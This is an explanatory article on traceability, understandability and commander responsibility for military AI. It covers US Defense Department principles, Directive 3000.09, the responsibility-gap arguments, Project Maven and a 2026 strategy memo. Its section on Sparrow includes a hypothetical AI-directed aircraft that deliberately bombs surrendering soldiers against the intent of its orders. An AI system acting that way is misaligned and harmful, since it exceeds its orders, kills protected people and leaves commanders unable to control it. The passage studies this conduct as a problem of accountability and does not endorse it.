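# Traceability and Understandability Requirements for Military AI, and Commander Responsibility for Weapons Use

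## What traceability, understandability and commander responsibility mean

Armed forces have come to require that the artificial intelligence (AI) they use be traceable and understandable. A system is traceable when qualified people can follow and audit its data sources, design choices, versions and actions. It is understandable when the people who rely on it can grasp what it does, when it fails and what its outputs mean, to the degree their role requires. Under a much older requirement, a human commander answers for how the force under their command uses its weapons. Militaries use AI for recruitment, training, repairs, surveillance and targeting. Targeting has drawn the most concern because an error there can kill people whom nobody meant to attack.

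### The principle of 2020

In February 2020 the US military adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, says the "Traceable" principle requires the department to develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was built and how to operate it. The principle also calls for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and design documentation.

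That sentence requires both that people understand the system and that its methods, data and design be open to audit. An organisation can meet either requirement without meeting the other. For example, a crew that has worked with a sensor for years may know when to distrust it, even though the manufacturer has lost the design records. A programme office may also hold complete and accurate documentation that no user has read.

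The principle does not list the relevant personnel or say how to measure an appropriate understanding, and a pilot, a software engineer and a general presumably need to understand different things. The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles with slightly altered wording in a memorandum that applied them to all its AI "of any scale", including office software. The principle headed "Responsible" links them to commanders because it keeps personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI while they exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

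### Five words that official texts mix up

Traceability and understandability are closely related to explainability, predictability and transparency. A low-stakes example helps distinguish them. Suppose an air force uses software that reads vibration sensors in its helicopters and warns mechanics when a gearbox is about to fail.

- **Traceability:** an inspector can find out which helicopters supplied the training data, who approved the current version and what warnings it issued last March.
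- **Understandability:** a mechanic knows that a red light calls for an inspection before the next flight, and that the software tends to miss faults in dusty air.
- **Explainability:** for one particular warning, the software or an engineer can point to the reason, such as a rise in vibration at one bearing.
- **Predictability:** the software behaves in service as its users expect from testing and training, including after the squadron moves to a desert.
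- **Transparency:** engineers can look inside the software, or the air force shows its test results to outsiders.

Transparency is the loosest of these terms. Branka Marijan, a researcher on military technology, treats it as an umbrella for most of the others. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) separates internal transparency, which concerns what a military's own people can know about a system, from external transparency towards other states and the public. It also cites a distinction the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine make between "display transparency" and explainability. Display transparency gives an operator the live view of the system needed to act within seconds, while explainability covers the reasons for an action or recommendation afterwards, which an investigator with months can use.

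A system can have some of these properties and lack others. After two years, mechanics may know that the gearbox warnings are nearly always right, even though no one can explain any of them. Software with perfect records can still fail in the desert. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) pairs two of the properties, saying that AI should do what people expect of it and for reasons they can follow. He prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because it also takes account of people's capacity to understand, since a technically correct explanation does not help a mechanic who cannot follow it.

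These terms are used less carefully in official texts. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), repeats the Traceable principle. It also calls for the technology and data behind a weapon to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and elsewhere for controls "readily understandable to trained operators". Its glossary defines none of these adjectives. "Explainable by" is also an odd phrase, because it seems to mean that staff should be able to explain the technology, whereas researchers in explainable AI usually want the software to give reasons for its outputs. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who used the terms differently, saying he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". He meant that he wanted to follow and monitor the critical parts of a process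 without knowing what every "neuron" was doing, which is close to what this vocabulary would call understandability.

### Why a learned model is harder to inspect

These properties are much harder to achieve in some kinds of software than in others. In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules themselves. An air-defence program might mark an object as hostile if it flies faster than 300 metres per second, heads towards the ship and sends no friendly identification signal. If the program marks a friendly jet as hostile, an engineer can find the line of code responsible and see that the jet's identification signal had failed.

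A learned model has no such line. Its developers gather examples, say a hundred thousand radar tracks that people have labelled hostile or harmless. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as it can make them. In a simple deep neural network, each layer performs a calculation of this form:

h = g(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers, W and b are the numbers that training sets, and g is a simple non-linear function. The result h becomes the input of the next layer. The last layer produces a score, perhaps 0.91 for "hostile", and a threshold turns the score into a label.

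An engineer can print out every weight in a large network, but there are millions or billions of them, and usually no single weight corresponds to speed, heading or any other reason a person would give. This is what people mean when they call such a model a "black box". Rule-based programs differ in degree. A program with many thousands of interacting rules can also be too complex for a person to follow, although each rule can still be understood on its own.

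The behaviour of a learned model also depends on its training examples. If every hostile track in the training set came from one coastline, the model may have learned to rely on some feature of that coastline. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists the quality, availability and biases of data among the reasons military AI can produce unpredictable and harmful results. Auditors of a learned system therefore have to examine the data as well as the code, which is why the 2020 principle mentions data sources. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) complains that policy makers and AI researchers still don't distinguish well between conventional autonomous weapons and those built on modern AI, even though the modern ones may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and make it harder to see which human is accountable.

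### Autonomous weapons and software that advises

US policy classifies weapons by how much they do without a human, not by whether they learned their behaviour. Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets after someone has switched it on, with no further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", so a human can watch and stop them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to popular phrases, with a human "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

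The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* shows that real weapons don't fit neatly into the categories. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, long before modern machine learning, and was arguably autonomous under the US definition. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a human must still make the final decision on each engagement. The same drone could fall into either category, depending on what its owner allows it to do.

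Much then depends on what it means for an operator to have "selected" a target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against one such formation, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm finds and attacks them one by one, it is no longer clear whether the commander selected those targets, or how far the commander should answer for a mistake.

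A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision, for instance by nominating a target, and a human then decides. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a stand-alone decision-support program can fall outside it while remaining subject to the 2020 principles. If a weapon system cues targets to its operator, the directive applies. (The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.) Decision-support systems are already in use. Israel's forces used AI to generate targets in Gaza, according to press investigations that Marijan cites, and Israel has replied that it does not let AI select targets without human involvement. If that is accurate, the software counts as decision support, but the reply does not establish how much the humans involved understood of what the software gave them.

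### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Three of its duties matter most for weapons, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets them out more fully than any other treaty. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts versions of all three duties.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An ammunition lorry is a lawful target, but striking it while it is parked beside a full school may be unlawful. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is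 feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

Each duty requires a judgement about facts, some of which software may now supply. A planner who receives the label "military vehicle" needs some idea of how often, and in what circumstances, the label is wrong before treating it as verification. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a commentary by a participant in a US Cyber Command legal conference, opens with the harder question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Even if an attacker needs reliability more than an explanation, a measured error rate helps only if the conditions of the attack resemble those in which it was measured.

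### A commander's own orders and other people's acts

Armed forces assign these judgements to people through the chain of command, which the White House memorandum defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control towards a lawful objective. Software may inform these people or carry out their instructions, but it holds no rank and cannot be tried in court.

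A commander can be responsible in two ways, the first of which is for the commander's own order. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. After twenty hours of fighting, every report he had agreed. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers saw movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

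Ramos's information was wrong, but he knew the men who gave it to him and could judge what a sniper sees through a scope. A commander who gets the same report from a learned model may have no comparable understanding of its source. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his sensors might have changed the outcome that day. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision, because it compares inputs with learned statistical patterns and, in his view, does not judge.

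A commander can also be responsible for the acts of subordinates. A company commander who learns that a patrol has been shooting prisoners and does nothing has given no unlawful order, but can still be liable under the doctrine of superior responsibility. This doctrine covers failing to prevent or punish crimes that the commander knew or should have known about, though the exact tests vary between courts and treaties. Many lawyers reserve the phrase "command responsibility" for this doctrine. "Commander responsibility" here means, more broadly, the duty to answer for weapons use in both situations. The difference matters for AI because a machine is more like a weapon that the commander orders into use than a soldier who can commit a crime.

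Under both kinds of responsibility, a commander must know something about a system to be answerable for using it, but how much is disputed. Marijan asks whether the commander has to understand how each node of the system connects to the others. She reports the view of the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood that a commander need only know when the system will work correctly and when it won't, and act on that knowledge. This is roughly how officers treat a missile or a radio. Marijan accepts that soldiers need not be programmers, but she objects that some explainability is necessary afterwards, when investigators have to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made a culpable choice.

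The two positions partly concern different moments. Wood describes what a commander needs before giving an order, while Marijan's objection concerns what an inquiry needs after something has gone wrong. Good records may serve the inquiry very well, but they help the commander much less. The commander may never have seen them and, under a principle that refers only to "relevant personnel", might not be among those expected to understand them.

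## Why worries about accountability produced these principles

In the 2000s, philosophers set out the worry that a machine might kill people and leave nobody to blame. Human rights lawyers took it up about a decade later. A staff revolt at Google in 2018, over software that helped people analyse drone video, pushed the Pentagon into writing its principles.

### Machines that learn on the job

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines break the ordinary rules for assigning responsibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

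1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Someone who runs an ordinary machine as its manual directs has that control, because the manual describes how the machine will behave. By switching it on, the operator accepts responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility passes to the manufacturer.
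3. A machine that goes on learning in use can act in ways that neither its operator nor its manufacturer could have predicted.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody had enough control to bear responsibility justly.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns from the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation. It may be possible to prove that the software will eventually reach the shortest average wait, but it learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors along the way. Matthias thought society could no longer do without such machines, and he wanted moral practice and legislation to deal with the responsibility gap.

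Matthias's claim about unpredictability is weaker for software that has stopped learning. Developers can "freeze" a model before release and test the exact version that goes into service. A frozen model may still fail on unfamiliar inputs, but its makers have lost less control than he described. Control also probably does not require predicting the particular act. People blame a man who lets a vicious dog loose in a park, even though he cannot know whom it will bite. Matthias rejected statistical knowledge as insufficient, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error. But artillery officers rely on that kind of knowledge whenever they fire near their own troops.

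### The programmer, the officer and the machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war and added the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regarded this as the minimum that respect for an enemy requires, and as a condition of prosecuting war crimes. In his view, isolated accidents do not violate the requirement, but a weapon does if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes.

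Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI identified its target correctly, and its orders were clear. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should face one when an AI does it.

The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on that risk. A system built to learn and choose will sometimes make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor wanted. Sparrow compared blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

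The commanding officer sent the aircraft into action but did not order the attack on the surrendering soldiers. Sparrow argued that if the aircraft really chose its own target, the officer would be punished for a decision they did not control.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself, but Sparrow held that nobody can be morally responsible unless they can be punished, and that punishment has to involve suffering. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but the aircraft would not suffer in a way that might satisfy a victim's relatives. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and its loss in battle would matter as much as a soldier's. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but don't understand enough to be held responsible for what they do. He concluded that using autonomous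 weapons would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who took the blame.

Sparrow's argument concerns a much stronger kind of autonomy than US policy does, because his machine acts on something like its own beliefs and desires. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, but he extended a version of the problem to systems in which a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have seconds to act on an icon that software has marked as hostile, and if the icon is wrong, it is unclear how far to blame the pilot. US Patriot missile batteries had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The pilot example is more relevant to current decision-support systems than the rogue bomber is.

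### Accepting a risk in advance

The main reply is that the officer knew the weapon might go wrong and used it anyway. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible for the decision to fire if one kills a farmer. Sparrow reported that armed forces preferred this answer, and he allowed that it may work where autonomy means only that a weapon is sometimes unpredictable. He objected that future weapons would have more freedom than this, because an officer's orders would influence what they did without determining it. Much of his case for excusing the officer depends on this extra freedom, but he conceded that its nature "must remain somewhat mysterious".

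Accepting a risk does little to make someone responsible for the outcome, though, unless they know roughly how large the risk is. Gunners have tables showing how widely their shells scatter, but an officer with a new image classifier may have nothing comparable for the terrain and enemy at hand, and may be under orders to use it. Responsibility also depends on exactly what the officer accepted. Someone who sends an untested weapon into a town deserves blame for recklessness, but is not necessarily guilty of murdering soldiers who tried to surrender. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers suggests the same, since people readily blame a commander for sending children to fight rather than for what the children then do.

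Other philosophers reply that an autonomous weapon is simply a tool and cannot deserve blame, so any blame for a death it causes belongs to the people who made or used it. But this argument doesn't establish that any of those people was at fault.

### A legal case for a ban

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, recast the philosophers' problem as a legal one. It covered weapons that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which the organisation said did not yet exist. Human Rights Watch argued that an officer would be directly criminally liable only in rare cases, such as deploying the weapon intending to kill civilians. It argued that the doctrine of superior responsibility would also fail, because a machine cannot form the intent that makes an act a crime, and its commander might not foresee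 the act, be able to prevent or punish it, or have effective control at the time.

Civil claims looked no more promising. The US military is immune from suits over its choice of weapons, its combat activities in wartime and its acts in foreign countries, and contractors who build to government specifications share much of that protection. Victims would also have to pay for experts who could explain the software to a court. Human Rights Watch considered a scheme that would compensate victims without proof of fault, but objected that money alone does not deter future crimes or condemn past ones.

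The organisation accepted that it would be relatively easy to hold a state responsible for what its weapons did. The gap it described was in holding individuals responsible, so a government might owe reparations for a massacre even though no person could stand trial for it.

Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty banning the weapons, which would prevent the accountability gap by keeping them out of arsenals. It did not trust limits on their use because of what had happened with cluster munitions. Defenders of cluster munitions had said armies could drop them lawfully on a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armed forces then used them widely in populated areas. The proposed ban excluded systems in which a human reviews and can veto each strike, so it did not cover software that only helps people find targets.

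### The revolt at Google

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that applied AI to the video and images used to guide air strikes, with Google as a partner. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), officials insisted that the software was meant only to reduce human analysts' workload. They also acknowledged that the ultimate aim was to help the military do its job better, which sometimes means finding and killing people.

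Some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 calling on the company to stop, and a number resigned. In June Google decided not to renew the contract and then published its own ethical principles, as ITPro's *Google publishes ethical code for AI following Project Maven fallout* (2018) reported. The next month the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel chaired by Google's former head Eric Schmidt, to propose principles for the military.

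The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* attributes the request to Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, following the revolt. The Board's executive director, Josh Marcuse, told Defense One that the demand came from within the department, especially from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, with Mattis's full support. Marcuse hoped that published guidelines would ease suspicion among "partners and potential partners" in Silicon Valley. The defence analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that the department had rules on autonomy in weapons but none on its wider use of AI, which included Maven.

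Worries about accountability therefore led to the principles indirectly. The Pentagon wanted help from engineers who were uneasy about how it would use their work, and it needed something to show them. When it adopted the principles in February 2020, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), said they were helping to regain the industry's support. By then, other companies had taken over Google's role in Maven, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and complained that "appropriate" could mean many things. Shanahan replied that the wording was deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and limit what soldiers could do. The principles did not ban any weapon, and they made commitments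 that companies could welcome.

### What the Board wanted from traceability

The Board had also consulted Suchman. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019), the long document supporting its recommendations, also names Dario Amodei, then research director of OpenAI; Yann LeCun of Facebook; Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross; and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They attended closed sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but taking part did not mean endorsing the result. Members of the public spoke at two hearings, and a government shutdown forced the Board to cancel a third. More than twenty generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinized a draft. Heather Roff, who had published on meaningful human control, helped to write the document, which gave the academic debate about responsibility a direct influence on it.

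But the Board gave reasons for traceability that had little to do with blame. The department's systems were growing more complex, and the Board wanted it to catch up with the tools and practices of commercial software companies. The Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had approved in May 2019.

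The Board proposed careful engineering practices. During development, the department should receive the design documents and know where the data came from. The Board recommended "datasheets", which record how people collected and labelled a dataset and what uses suit it, and mentioned "model cards", which do a similar job for a trained model. After deployment, engineers could test a system with invented cases to find bias or brittleness, or to see whether conditions had drifted from those of its training. Units could review its performance after missions, although small devices at the front might lack storage for the data. The Board also suggested logging who had used a system and for what purpose. Here it did connect its proposal to accountability, saying that such records could reduce misuse and "reinforce the principle of responsibility".

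The Board discussed blame mainly under the heading "Responsible". It regarded AI systems as tools without legal or moral agency, and placed responsibility on people in three layers. The first covers those who design, buy and test a system, and the second covers the commanders and operators who use it in combat. The third covers what happens afterwards, when the military can discipline its own members and other states can hold the United States responsible.

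The Board wrote that responsibility requires commanders to meet "certain epistemic thresholds". They need training, information about how the system behaves and an awareness of the situation. The Board compared this with consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. In effect, it added a condition to the reply about accepting a risk in advance: a commander who does not know what the system is likely to do has not really accepted the risk of using it. Elsewhere in the document, the Board stated that commanders, operators and legal advisers need an appropriate understanding of the technology under their authority. But the Traceable principle it recommended required that understanding only of "technical experts".

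### What changed between 2019 and 2020

The department did not have to follow the Board's advice, and it altered the wording of all five principles. These changes, taken from the Board's text and the official version in JAIC's *A Closer Look* (2020), bear most closely on responsibility:

| Subject | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must understand the technology | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
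| Who exercises judgement and remains responsible | "human beings" | "DoD personnel" |
| What they are responsible for | development, deployment, use and outcomes | development, deployment and use |
| How a misbehaving system stops | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |

Shanahan said that lawyers had made most of the changes to suit the language to the department, and that the final version kept "the spirit and intent" of the original. He also said "relevant personnel" was an improvement because it is broader than "technical experts". Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), which reported these remarks, gave no specific reason for the other changes in the table, so what they imply is a matter of inference.

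The change from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" probably helps commanders, because it allows the principle to cover the people who use a system as well as those who build it. This fits what the Board had written about commanders elsewhere. The 2019 principle described how advanced the department's "AI engineering discipline" should be, whereas the 2020 version applied to the capabilities the department develops and deploys. An inspector can therefore ask whether the people around a particular system understand it. However, "relevant personnel" is less specific than "technical experts", and the department could still decide that only its engineers are relevant.

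The department may have chosen "DoD personnel" simply because it can give orders only to its own people. But the older phrase, "human beings", included a contractor's engineers, and "DoD personnel" may leave them out. Google's staff on Maven were contractors of this kind. The older phrase also made it clearer that responsibility belongs to people rather than software.

Dropping "outcomes" matters most for the responsibility gap. If people remain responsible for outcomes, somebody has to answer for whatever a machine does, even something nobody foresaw. That would close the gap, but it would be unfair to officers in the way Sparrow described. The lawyers may have had a similar concern, because the law of war judges commanders on the information available to them at the time, as the Board noted in an appendix. They may also have wanted to avoid suggesting that the department was liable for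 every accident. Either motive would fit another small change, from "judgment" to "judgment and care". Care describes how a person acts, so an officer could meet the 2020 standard by making a careful decision that still ended in disaster, and nobody would be to blame for the deaths.

The department's new wording on shutting systems down is also looser, since it leaves open who or what would do it. The Board had debated whether to require that a human be able to switch a system off, and compromised on "human or automated."

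### Would good records have answered Sparrow?

If Sparrow's bomber had met every requirement for traceability, investigators could establish which version of the software it was running, what data had shaped it, who had approved it and what the officer had ordered. Human Rights Watch had warned that operators and programmers would try to shift blame to one another, and good logs make this harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to assign responsibility.

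But Sparrow stipulated that the attack in his example was deliberate and that the orders were clear, and he still found nobody who deserved the blame. Better records might change that, depending on what they contained. If a test report had warned that the software attacked surrendering troops, and the officer had read it and launched the aircraft anyway, the officer would be to blame for a reckless decision. If the programme office had suppressed the report, it would deserve much of the blame. But if everyone had done competent work and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the attack, the records would show that no one was at fault, and the responsibility gap would remain.

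Records are more useful if they reach people before the next attack. Human Rights Watch asked whether an unlawful act by one robot would put a commander on notice about every other robot with the same programming. A shared log of incidents would strengthen the case that it did, because a commander who had received the log would find it harder to plead ignorance. But somebody has to send commanders the information in a form they can use, and a datasheet written for engineers may not be suitable. Technical limits can also leave records incomplete. The Board admitted that engineers cannot trace all the data behind a system that keeps learning in use, and suggested regular probes as a substitute.

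Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI creates four separate responsibility gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, meaning people's readiness to prevent harm. Traceability is most useful for the two kinds of accountability, which involve explaining events to those affected and to the public. Culpability still depends on what people knew and controlled at the time. Sparrow thought the relatives of the dead were entitled to learn who was responsible and why the killing took place. An audit trail may give them some of this information even when there is nobody to punish.

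## Finding the requirements that apply to a United States weapon programme

A programme office keeps this kind of audit trail because a rule requires it. For an American weapon, that rule may be a law, a presidential order, a departmental policy or a contract clause, and officials can waive some of these much more easily than others.

Suppose a programme manager is buying a small armed drone. At first, an operator will select a vehicle on a screen and the drone will fly into it. A year later, an upgrade will let the drone search an area and choose vehicles by itself. The manager needs to find every rule that covers the drone before and after the upgrade, and to know which prevails if two conflict.

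### What outranks what

| Kind of rule | Example in December 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The annual defence authorisation acts | Congress, normally with the President's signature |
| Presidential memorandum | NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 | The President |
| Directive | Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Departmental memo | The AI strategy of 9 January 2026 | The Secretary |
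| Principle | The five AI principles of February 2020 | The Secretary |
| Contract | The drone maker's agreement with the department | Both parties, within the rules above |

The law of war applies as well, and no departmental policy can excuse a programme from it.

This ranking is approximate. A directive normally outranks a memo, but the Secretary signed the January memo and a Deputy Secretary approved the directive, so the memo could well prevail where they conflict. The five principles would be fairly weak on their own, but the directive requires the AI in weapons to be consistent with them, so for the drone they are as binding as the directive.

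A contract also matters in practice because the maker probably holds the training data and design records. If the contract does not require the maker to hand them over, the manager may have a duty to field an auditable drone without being able to audit it.

Existing statutes barely address whether anyone must understand a weapon. A major acquisition programme must complete operational testing before full production. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Neither provision covers traceability, so most of the manager's detailed duties come from the directive.

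### What the directive requires of armed systems

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so it applies to the drone from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012.

The clause on auditable and explainable technology appears in a short list of design requirements, next to cybersecurity and protection against tampering. It requires "appropriate" measures, given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference, so the requirement is stricter when the possible harm is greater. An error by this drone could kill a family in a car, so the manager could hardly argue that the clause requires very little. But the clause does not say what records would satisfy an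 auditor. The directive leaves it to two offices, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) and the research under secretary, to turn the AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

The rules on interfaces are more specific. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and should show what the operator has to do and what the system will do. The system must give clear feedback on its status, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The interface rules do not require a reason for each output, so an operator could have all of this and still not know why the drone had picked out one lorry rather than another.

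The directive also requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must also use a system in line with its design, testing, training and approval. If engineers have tested the drone only in open country, a combatant commander who sends it into a town may breach the directive even if the attack is lawful.

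The clause most useful for a commander's understanding requires the military departments to review training and doctrine to ensure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Unlike the Traceable principle, this clause mentions commanders explicitly. It is still weaker than it might be, because the directive requires the departments to certify operators' training but not commanders'. The directive also does not expressly forbid an officer who has missed the training from authorising an attack.

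### Which weapons go to senior officials

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. This senior review is separate from the ordinary acquisition process and its legal checks.

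The drone does not need it at first, because an operator selects each target and the drone has no autonomous mode. The department should still document that decision. The drone will need it after the upgrade, because the drone will then be able to select and attack vehicles by itself. Keeping the old mode as an option would not remove that need, because the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

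Three groups of autonomous weapons escape the senior review:

- operator-supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only materiel such as incoming missiles
- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

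None of these fits a drone that hunts for vehicles. The reviewers would check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the drone would stay within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions if it could not. Before fielding, they would also verify that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it to understand the system's limits.

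An approved weapon has to go back to the officials if a new algorithm, mission, environment or set of targets differs substantially from what they approved. The programme has some discretion over what counts as "substantially" different, although a working group can advise on whether a system needs review. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Software that only recommends targets may never reach these officials. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which suggests that it was written mainly for systems that deliver force. According to Just Security's description of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military had already used its Maven Smart System in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),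 a Washington think tank, argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much more software under review and require the department to distinguish targeting tools from ordinary maps and databases.

### The memo of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He describes military AI as a race and tells his staff to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

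He then tells them to remove "blockers" to several things, including data sharing, test and evaluation, certification and contracting. Read literally, this covers obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing and certification are among the obstacles. A test director could therefore cite the sentence to ask for more resources, and a manager could cite it to shorten a test programme.

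The memo also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is not a statute so, read literally, the memo might let the board waive the directive's clauses on auditable data and understandable controls, as well as the senior review. That would go further than the directive's own waiver, which covers only the senior review and which only the Deputy Secretary can grant, in cases of urgent military need. The memo does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether Hegseth meant the board's power to extend to it. The research under secretary, who establishes the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

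Hegseth wants vendors' latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. This part of the memo is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so it would probably not affect a drone that runs only a small image classifier, but it could affect targeting software built on a commercial model. One of the memo's seven priority projects, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

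The directive requires appropriate testing of changes to a weapon's software, and a substantial change to an autonomous weapon may require a new senior review. Doing all this in 30 days would be hard, though the directive also calls for systems that engineers can reprogram quickly. A fast schedule is also a problem for commanders, because an officer may spend months learning that a model mistakes buses for missile launchers at dusk and then receive a replacement with different weaknesses.

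The memo's section on "Responsible AI" uses the phrase very differently from how it was used in 2020. It opposes models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to include standard language allowing "any lawful use". The section does not discuss who is responsible for an attack. The "single accountable leaders" the memo calls for are accountable for delivering projects on time.

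Finally, Hegseth directs the CDAO to make existing AI guidance consistent with the memo. He does not name or expressly repeal the five principles, so they still seem to apply, especially to weapons, where the directive incorporates them. Nothing in the memo conflicts with keeping design records. The more likely problem is that a manager whose superiors track the number of days until deployment will have less time to keep good records or check that anyone has read them.

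### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, outranks all of these departmental documents. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not use the words "traceable" or "explainable".

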